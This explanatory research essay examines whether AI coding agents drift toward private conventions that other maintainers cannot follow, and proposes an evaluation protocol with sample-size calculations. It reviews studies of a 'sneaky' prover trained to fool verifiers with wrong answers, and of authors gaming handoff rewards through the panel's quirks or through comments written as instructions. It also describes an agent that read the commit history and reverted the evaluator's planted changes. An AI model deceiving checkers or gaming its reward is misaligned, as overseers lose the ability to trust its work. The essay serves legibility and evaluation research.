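Researchers have seen this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and share a small supply of hints. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) tested agents that had learned the game by playing with copies of themselves. Those trained with a method called SAD coordinated well with their own copies but failed with SAD agents from other training runs. The paper's method, Other-Play, removes some of the conventions that agents develop when they train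 this way.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) measures how conventions affect scores in the three-player game, where a perfect score is 25. Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 with the partners they had trained with, but 17.36 with partners from separate runs of the same method. Agents at the first level of off-belief learning, which use no conventions, scored 20.52 and 20.41 respectively. Doing without conventions therefore lowered the score by about 3.5 points with a familiar partner and raised it by about 3 with a stranger.

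The incentive is probably weaker in code than in Hanabi. Hints in Hanabi are scarce, so a secret second meaning makes a hint more valuable. A programmer can add a label or a comment with almost no effort, so the packed number would give Model A a lasting advantage only if something else favoured it, such as a limit on program length.

### No training run has tested this on code

Searches of research preprints found no training run that rewards the author of code for a later maintainer's success. Nobody has observed the drift towards private conventions in code, which is a prediction from incentives. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts their rewards into five types, none of which involves a later maintainer: running the code, similarity to a reference, success at retrieving the right code, test coverage,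 and learned preferences.

Some newer work rewards quality directly. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) has an agent inspect and rank the solutions that pass the tests, and gives the worse ones less credit. But a grader can reward only code that looks maintainable, because nobody attempts the next change.

To test the prediction, a developer could train two copies of one model, one with a self-maintenance reward and the other with a handoff reward. At regular intervals, a third model that took no part in the training would attempt follow-on tasks on both copies' code. If private conventions were forming, the first copy would keep getting better at maintaining its own programs while the third model did worse on them.

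### Evidence from reasoning and notes

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers is like an agent that maintains its own code. It builds on its own earlier text, and if training rewards only the final answer, that text doesn't have to make sense to anyone else.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family in this way on grade-school maths. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several ways in one solution, and its text later became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

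In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning partway and had a second model finish it. Late in answer-only training, the second model succeeded less often, although the first model's own accuracy held steady. The incentive argument predicts the same pattern for code. But the cause may be simpler than private conventions, since training doesn't reward tidy text if nobody else reads it.

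Among finished models, skill is only loosely linked to hard-to-follow reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave partial reasoning from 12 open models to much weaker ones. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the weaker models slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, ranked first.

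Training on notes gives some evidence against the prediction. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to continue from their own summaries (compaction). The same weights write and read each summary, and both steps share a reward for solving the task, so this is close to a self-maintenance reward. GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified after this training, compared with 64.5% when training did not reward the summaries. Its summaries grew longer and more detailed with the reward, and became shorter without it.

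So rewarding a model for helping itself doesn't have to produce shorthand, at least when the model has room to write things out. Li and colleagues do not report whether another model could use the trained summaries. Before training, a smaller model from the same developer, GLM-4.7-Flash, solved 55.5% of tasks with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B and 50.5% with its own, so it had no special advantage in reading its own notes.

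### Rewarding text that another reader can use

Kirchner and colleagues then added a reader's judgment to the reward. In their prover-verifier game, a small model, the verifier, is trained to predict whether a solution is correct. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince the verifier, which exposes errors the verifier misses. Each round trains a verifier on solutions from all earlier provers, then trains the prover against it.

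The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that batch:

| | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| V′ above 0, correct answer | +V′ | −V′ |
| V′ above 0, wrong answer | −V′ | +V′ |
| V′ at or below 0 | −1 | −1 |

Over several rounds, human contractors became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's and were correct much more often. No people took part in the training, so writing for a small model also helped people. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions became harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

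Verifiers worked when they had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One as large as the prover produced strong provers, but their solutions were also hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. If the result holds for code, a maintainer as large as the author may put too little pressure on the author to write clearly, even if the two do not share weights.

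Training for legibility also lowered accuracy, with the game reaching 60% compared with about 80% for answer-only training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. In their small-scale test, the rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the original game reached 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check. The equivalent for code would be a second model that refactors a working program for its next maintainer, with the existing tests used to catch changes in behaviour.

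Lee and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended on whether another model could use its reasoning, as a maintainer must, rather than only judge it, as a verifier does. They cut the reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a smaller frozen model continue from there. The reward gave the frozen model's answer ten times as much weight as the first model's own. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose to 77.0%, compared with 76.2% for answer-only training, and the smaller model could finish the reasoning more often wherever the cut came. But a Llama model trained the same way had an accuracy of 45.0%, compared with 50.0% for answer-only training.

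Others have applied the same idea to text that helps a coding model. *CoRe-Code* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a planner by how many tests a frozen coder's programs pass when the coder follows the plan. *CODESKILL* (2026) rewards a model for writing reusable instructions that help a frozen coding agent, and *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a summariser on how a frozen solver continues. These are handoff rewards, so a developer could plausibly build one for code. It would take more compute, because a maintainer would have to complete a whole follow-on task for every reward.

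### How a handoff reward can fail

An author trained on handoffs may learn what suits the panel instead of what makes code maintainable. It could adopt idioms that work well with the panel, or write comments as instructions that those models tend to follow. Lee and colleagues used the same Qwen model to supply the reward and to measure how well reasoning transferred, so some of the gain may be specific to that reader. The author's accuracy also depended on the reader. It was 74.0% with a Llama model of similar size, below the result of answer-only training, and 77.6% with a Qwen model half that size. The author was also a Qwen model, so sharing a model family with the reader may have helped, or the Llama model may have been worse at maths.

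Different readers tend to agree, which is somewhat reassuring. Roytburg and colleagues ranked the 12 models' reasoning once with Phi-3-Mini as the reader and once with Llama-3.2-1B, and the rankings correlated at 0.90. But none of those models had been trained to score well with either reader, and such training could weaken the agreement. The developer should keep at least one maintainer out of the panel and check that its results improve too. If people will maintain the code, the maintainers kept out should include people, because, as *The Convention Gap* (2026) concludes from earlier Hanabi research, success between AI agents need not predict success with humans.

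The author could also do the maintainer's work in advance. If many follow-on tasks ask for a second currency, model A may learn to support ten currencies in every program, even when the users need only one. The maintainer then succeeds because little is left to do. Running the follow-on tests before the maintainer starts detects finished features, but not half-built ones. Varied follow-on tasks make guesses less likely to be right, and a penalty for unrequested code discourages guessing. The penalty should be mild, because some preparation, such as a common interface for programming languages in the code-search problem, is good design.

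Comments are harder to control because the next maintainer needs some of them. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, gave a weak model three small codebases with rules that the code did not reveal, such as the order in which to apply access permissions. The model failed all three attempts on each codebase without a description of the rule and succeeded every time with one. Descriptions that only restated readable code made no difference. In another test, a 664-word description worked as well as a 38-word one with the same facts.

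A handoff reward would therefore usefully teach model A to explain the packed number, but it would give model A little reason not to write a paragraph above every other line as well. In tests on real repositories, longer documentation sometimes made results slightly worse, so the reward may discourage padding a little. A direct penalty for length would be more reliable, as long as it is small enough that model A still gains by including needed explanations.

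A weak maintainer creates a different problem. If it can't follow code that spans several files, the author may put everything in one file or repeat a rule wherever the maintainer might look for it. To prevent this, the panel needs maintainers strong enough to work with a sensible design. If the maintainer struggles with complex features, the author may get more reward by leaving them out of the first version. Requiring the first task's tests to pass before giving any reward prevents this, at least for features the tests cover.

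Only fitting code to other models' quirks and pandering to weak models are specific to handoffs. A self-maintenance reward could also lead model A to build features early or pad its code with comments.

### Training the maintainer instead

A developer can also leave the author alone and train the maintainer to cope with unfamiliar code. Zhong and colleagues did this in *CROCODIL*, after finding that most of their models rewrote more of other models' code than of their own. They trained Olmo3 7B, the heaviest editor, on 355 tasks in which it had to change functions written by Qwen3.5. For each task it made eight attempts, and training favoured those that scored above the others. The reward multiplies two parts:

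reward = similarity × execution

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × Dₘ ÷ Dₕ)

execution = 0.2 × builds + 0.4 × share of old tests passed + 0.4 × share of new tests passed

D measures the size of an edit as (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). Dₘ is the model's edit, and Dₕ is the edit the project's developers made to their own version of the function. "Builds" is 1 if the code compiles and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is a product, even a tiny edit earns nothing if the code does not compile.

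Suppose the developers changed 99 characters on 4 lines, so Dₕ is 100 × 5 = 500. A successful edit of the same size scores 1 ÷ 1.33, or 0.75. If the model instead changes 399 characters on 19 lines, Dₘ is 8,000, and a fully successful edit scores only 0.16. If the model changes nothing and the function still builds and passes its old tests, the score is 0.60. A successful edit then scores higher than no edit only if Dₘ is less than about twice Dₕ.

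The table compares Olmo3 7B before and after training. Edit size is scaled from 0 to 1 across seven editors, so the values differ from those in the earlier comparison of five editors.

| Author of the starting code | Edit size before | Edit size after | All tests passed before | All tests passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 16.92% | 19.07% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.54 | 0.22 | 16.23% | 18.42% |
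| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 | 0.24 | 20.00% | 25.33% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 12.36% | 20.85% |
| Olmo3 7B itself | 0.47 | 0.21 | 24.05% | 20.25% |

After training, the model's edits shrank by more than half on every author's code, partly because some edits failed or were never made. On tasks the model solved both before and after training, its edits to other models' code shrank by about a quarter to two-fifths.

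Although the training used only Qwen3.5's code, the success rate rose on all four other models' code, most of all on Haiku 4.5's. This suggests the model learned a general restraint and not just how to read Qwen3.5's code. One task called for a single new case in a function. The trained model added only that case, while the untrained model also invented a new data type with invalid syntax, and its code did not compile.

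After training, the model succeeded on 16 of 79 tasks involving its own code, down from 19, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhong and colleagues say they expected no improvement on these tasks because the model already made fewer excessive edits to its own functions. But its edits to its own code started out about as large as its edits to other models' code and shrank just as much, so this explanation is not very convincing. They suggest switching the training off for the model's own code, which is possible because its effects are stored in a removable set of extra weights, but the user would have to know which model wrote each function.

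The trained model also became too reluctant to edit. It returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of cases, and it often failed to apply a new name throughout the code. In one task that required replacing an old error type with a new one, it kept the old type and made an unrelated change, while the untrained model made the replacement. The 0.60 reward for leaving the code unchanged may have encouraged this, although only 19 to 37% of the unchanged functions compiled, depending on the author, so leaving them unchanged often earned little or no reward.

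Training a maintainer on many coding styles could make idiosyncratic code less of a problem, since an unfamiliar style would hurt the maintainer's performance less. But it wouldn't make the code clearer for people. Authors trained only with such maintainers would also have less reason to write clearly, because their private conventions would do less harm.

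## Sizing, checking and reading an evaluation

An evaluator can test whether only model A can follow model A's code by having models A and B write the same programs and then extend both their own and each other's. The four-cell formula estimates own-code advantage from the results. An estimate near zero is reassuring only if the evaluation had enough tasks, and the right kind, to detect idiosyncratic code.

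### The protocol

1. Choose pairs of tasks. The first task should leave the author free to decide how the program stores its data and divides up its work, and the follow-on task should depend on those decisions. Describe both tasks only by behaviour that a user can observe.
2. Have models A and B each complete the first task in the same harness, without seeing the follow-on task.
3. Run the first task's hidden tests on both versions and keep the task only if both pass. Run the follow-on tests too, and drop the task if either version already passes all of them.
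4. Replace each version's commit history with a single commit, and remove anything that names the author.
5. Have each model attempt the follow-on task on both versions. This takes four fresh sessions, all with the same instruction and no notes except the documents in the repository.
6. If a person has written a version that passes the same tests, have both models extend that version as well.
7. Run the same hidden tests on every result, and record how much work each session took.

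A badly chosen follow-on task can make the evaluation useless. If the owner of the receipt program asks for wider columns in the printed table, nobody has to touch the packed number, so the evaluation will miss it. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, most tasks lead the agent through the parts of the repository where the two versions differ most. The task descriptions name no files or functions, so the agent has to find those parts itself.

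The third step can remove most of the tasks. Patel and colleagues began with 1,377 suitable tasks and had 406 left on which all four models' code passed their filter. On FeatBench, 16 of 124 tasks remained. Fewer tasks will be removed with two models than with four, but an evaluator should still expect to write far more first tasks than the final analysis uses.

The remaining tasks are also ones that both models could handle, and a model may write its strangest code when it is struggling. The evaluator should therefore report how many versions by each model failed the first tests, how many already solved the follow-on task, and how many tasks remained. Separate counts for each model matter because the weaker model limits how many tasks remain, as Olmo3 7B did in the *CROCODIL* study by Zhong and colleagues.

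The four cells show whether model A's code suits model A better than it suits model B. They don't show whether both models' code is worse than what a person would have written, so the evaluation also includes a human version. This should be code the models are unlikely to have seen in training, such as a private project or a program written for the evaluation.

### How many tasks

The number of tasks needed depends on how often two runs of the same task end differently. In the simpler case, one model extends two versions of each program. The outcomes differed in 412 of 1,996 pairs (21%) in SWE-Maintain and in about 18% of pairs in CodeThread, so 20% is a reasonable assumption.

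Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks. With one run per version, it reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Each pair scores +1, 0 or −1, so the variance is roughly the share of pairs that differ. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points, the evaluator needs

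n = 7.84 × 0.20 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 627

The exact variance is slightly smaller (0.20 − 0.05²) and gives 619 pairs, so about 625 is a sensible target. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many pairs.

For own-code advantage, each task supplies two differences. One is model A's result on its own version minus its result on model B's, and the other is the same for model B. The estimate is half their sum. If the two differences are independent and each has a variance of 0.20, half their sum has a variance of ¼ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.10, so

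n = 7.84 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 314

Each of these tasks takes four follow-on runs instead of two, so the total is about 1,250 either way. If 40% of first tasks pass the filter, the evaluator must start with 785, and writing two versions of each adds 1,570 runs.

The two differences won't be quite independent. If model A's version of a program has a hidden defect, both models will tend to fail on it, which lowers model A's difference and raises model B's. A correlation of −0.3 would reduce the variance to 0.07 and the number of tasks needed to about 220. But some programs may leave more room for private conventions than others. Both differences would be larger on those programs, which would increase the number of tasks needed. A pilot with about 50 tasks would give a rough estimate of the variance.

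*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) shows how misleading half of such a grid can be. Codex GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote solutions to programming problems, and each then reviewed and revised both its own drafts and the other's. On Claude's drafts, Claude's own review left the pass rate unchanged, while GPT-5.5's review lowered it by 8.6 points. That looks like a large advantage for a model working on its own code. On GPT-5.5's drafts, however, GPT-5.5's review raised the pass rate by 12.9 points and Claude's by 18.1. The four-cell formula gives an own-work advantage of only

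½ × (0 + 12.9 + 8.6 − 18.1) = 1.7 points

The published counts imply 116 problems. With the variance assumed above, a study of that size could reliably detect only an advantage of about 8 points or more.

### Testing a difference

For one maintainer and two versions, the standard method is McNemar's test, which measures how unevenly the tasks with different outcomes split between the two versions:

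z = (solved only from one version − solved only from the other) ÷ √(number of tasks that differ)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In the earlier example, model A solved 12 tasks only when starting from human code and 8 only when starting from its own, so z is 4 ÷ √20, or 0.89. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With 20 tasks whose results differ, the split would have to be at least 15 to 5 to be significant.

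McNemar's test has several versions, and the choice between them matters when few tasks differ. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The "exact" version was too cautious and often missed real differences. A variant called mid-p detected more of them and never exceeded the intended 5% rate of false alarms. For the 53-to-36 split in SWE-Maintain's working code, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.09 and mid-p gives about 0.07, so the choice would not have changed the conclusion.

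Own-code advantage combines four results per task, so McNemar's test does not apply directly. Instead, the evaluator halves the sum of the two differences for each task, averages these scores across tasks, and derives an interval from how much they vary.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

Running every task several times reduces chance variation between runs, but not the variation between tasks. Suppose each accounts for half of the 0.20 variance in the simple comparison. Running each version twice on every task would reduce the variance to 0.15 and the number of tasks needed from 627 to 470. But the total number of runs would rise from about 1,250 to 1,880, so adding new tasks is more efficient as long as the evaluator can find them. Even with unlimited repeats, the comparison would still need at least 314 tasks.

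*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) had this limit. With 36 tasks, the smallest effect on correctness it could reliably detect ranged from 3 to 21 points, depending on the model. It concludes that adding tasks, not repeats, would have helped.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that two runs per agent are typically enough to detect a 5-point difference on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, while detecting 2 points takes nine runs and 1 point takes 36. These estimates are for comparing agents on those particular 500 tasks. Miller's formula treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population, which is the right approach for a claim about a model's code in general. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is no substitute for more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still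 varied at a temperature of zero, and Miller points out that lowering it also changes the model's behaviour.

An evaluator who repeats the test should repeat the writing too, because the same model may design the program differently each time. Model A may label the fields of a receipt in one session and pack them into a number in the next. For experiments with many versions of the same repository, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jagged Frontier* that a fixed number of maintenance runs gives a more precise average when each run uses a different version than when several runs share each of a few versions. By the same argument, a second run of the follow-on task should start from a newly written program, provided that writing it is not too expensive.

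Tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of tasks from different repositories. Miller found that on one reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring this grouping. If an evaluation has m tasks per repository and scores within a repository have a correlation of r, it needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many tasks as it would with one task per repository. With six tasks per repository and a correlation of 0.1, it needs 471 tasks instead of 314.

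The correction may be smaller in practice. Pan and colleagues computed their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole repositories at random and recalculating the result. Their interval for the combined score is 4.2 points wide, and I calculate that it would have been 3.8 if the pairs were independent. Making up for the extra width takes about a fifth more tasks, roughly 380 instead of 314.

### What to measure besides the resolve rate

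Two versions of a program can lead to the same resolve rate even when one takes much more work to maintain. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* is the best demonstration so far. Agents created three of its six pairs of repositories by degrading clean code, which they did by merging helper functions into their callers, duplicating logic and adding dead code, and the other three by cleaning up messy code. Tests checked that the behaviour stayed the same.

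Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each task ten times on each version, 660 trials in all. Its pass rate hardly changed, but on the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

The drop in revisited files is the most convincing result, because it appeared in all six pairs, ranging from 7% to 69%. The token savings are less certain. Six of the 33 tasks were controls, set in code that was identical in both versions, yet the agent still read 3.8% more tokens on the cleaner side. Of the other 27 tasks, 16 needed fewer input tokens in the cleaner version and 11 needed more. The savings came mostly from tasks that spanned several modules. On tasks centred on one complicated function or class, the agent read slightly more on the cleaner side, probably because the clean-up spread the logic over more functions.

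Pass rates above 90% also left little room for the cleaner code to do better. An evaluator who wants the resolve rate to be informative should choose follow-on tasks that the models solve about half the time.

Token counts also vary between identical runs and depend on how heavily the code is commented. In the cleanliness study, the highest input token count among ten identical trials was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. In one pair, the agent at first read 1.2% more tokens on the cleaner version, which had about 8,000 more lines of comments. After the researchers evened out the comments, it read 18% fewer tokens on the cleaner version. If model A writes long comments, maintainers may therefore use more tokens on its code even though they find it easier to follow.

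Failed runs stop at different points, so it is best to compare effort only where every run succeeded. Pan and colleagues did this for the 325 later tasks that agents completed from both starting points. Agents used about 3% more tokens when they started from their own code (interval from 3% fewer to 8% more). Edit size is a weaker measure here, since the models in *CROCODIL* made smaller edits to their own code without succeeding more often.

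It also helps to count broken old tests separately from failed new ones. In the code-review study, GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's failing drafts and broke 13 working ones, which the pass rate shows only as a net loss of 10. A maintainer who misreads the packed number will typically add the second currency but break the refunds. If model B breaks more old behaviour in model A's code than in its own, and model A shows no such pattern, that is a more specific sign of idiosyncratic code than a lower resolve rate is.

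The evaluator should name one main outcome before looking at the data. The cleanliness study recorded ten measures. If ten measures are independent, testing each at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Checking that the evaluation would notice

If the estimate is near zero, the evaluator needs to know whether the evaluation could have detected an effect. The evaluator can test this with a positive control, by making the code harder to maintain in a known way, without changing its behaviour, and repeating the follow-on tasks.

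Mahmud and colleagues measured what such rewrites do to coding agents. Their software picks three of 14 kinds of change at random and applies them throughout a repository. Some are ordinary edits, such as swapping the branches of a condition or renaming local variables. Others add clutter, such as unused methods named after words in the task, which mislead an agent that searches for those words. For each kind of change, the researchers ran the full test suites of three projects, and no test result changed.

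The study tested four models in two harnesses on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, which makes 16 configurations. In each configuration, the agent attempted each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The resolve rate was lower on the rewritten code in 13 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in 6. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in the harness mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of that drop. The significance tests account for chance variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often rewriting the code would lower the resolve rate on other tasks.

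Costs changed more consistently. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more in all eight configurations. On SWE-bench Pro, they cost more only in the OpenCode harness.

These rewrites are too mild to serve as a control for the resolve rate. The average drop across the 16 configurations was about 2 points, and detecting a drop that small with single runs would take more than 3,000 pairs. An evaluation with 314 tasks could miss it and still detect an own-code advantage of 5 points.

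Replacing names throughout a repository has a larger effect, at least on code that models know. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen and colleagues found that renaming alone lowered resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 7.4 points and at least doubled the number of input tokens. On the tasks newer than the model, all their changes together left the resolve rate unchanged but still raised input tokens by 22%. The programs in this protocol are new to both models, so a renaming control may well affect only effort.

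A more basic limitation of these controls is that rewriting a program may make it harder for both model A and model B to work on. The four-cell formula is designed to cancel differences that affect both models, so the own-code estimate could stay at zero even when the evaluation works correctly.

To test the estimate itself, the evaluator can add a private convention to each model's programs in a separate set of runs. The rewritten programs store some of their data in an unexplained encoding, like the packed number, and only the model that wrote the program gets a note explaining it. If the missing note lowers the other model's score by 20 points and the author's score stays the same, the estimate should rise by 20 points. If the estimate barely changes, either the follow-on tasks don't depend on how the program stores its data, or the other model can work out the encoding without help. The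 evaluator can tell which by checking whether the successful runs used the encoded data.

The evaluator should also run two batches from identical code, as in the first task of SWE-Maintain, and check that they score about the same.

The agent must not be able to see what the evaluator has changed, which is one reason to reduce the commit history to a single commit. In one run, an agent using MiniMax M2.5 saw in the history that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and reverted the repository before fixing the bug. Mahmud and colleagues had to limit the number of misleading additions because agents often noticed them and undid everything.

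### Reading the results

With 314 tasks, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero therefore makes an own-code advantage of 5 points unlikely, but an estimate of 2 points does not, since its interval runs from −1.5 to 5.5. Neither estimate is statistically significant, so the evaluator should report the interval as well as whether the result is significant.

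Own-code advantage is only one of the things to measure. The table compares maintainers' results on model A's code with their results on human-written code that does the same thing. The human maintainers are new to both programs.

| Results on model A's code | Likely reading | Check that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Models A and B and people all do as well as on human code | Any competent maintainer can take over the code | Plant a private convention. If the results don't change, the evaluation may be unable to detect idiosyncratic code. |
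| Everyone does worse | The code is hard for anyone to extend | Run both versions on many extra inputs. If maintainers do worse only where the outputs differ, the cause is hidden defects. |
| Model A does as well, but model B and people do worse | The code is idiosyncratic | Confirm that model A had no extra notes, then add a third model. If it does as well as model A, the code is not legible only to its author. |
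| Models A and B do as well, but people do worse | The code follows conventions that models share, or there is too much of it for a person to read | Give new groups of people time to study each version first. If the gap closes, people can maintain the code once they have learned it. |
| Everyone solves as many tasks, but only model A does so without extra effort | Others can maintain the code at a higher cost | Even out the comments and repeat the runs. If the difference disappears, it came from the length of the comments or from chance. |
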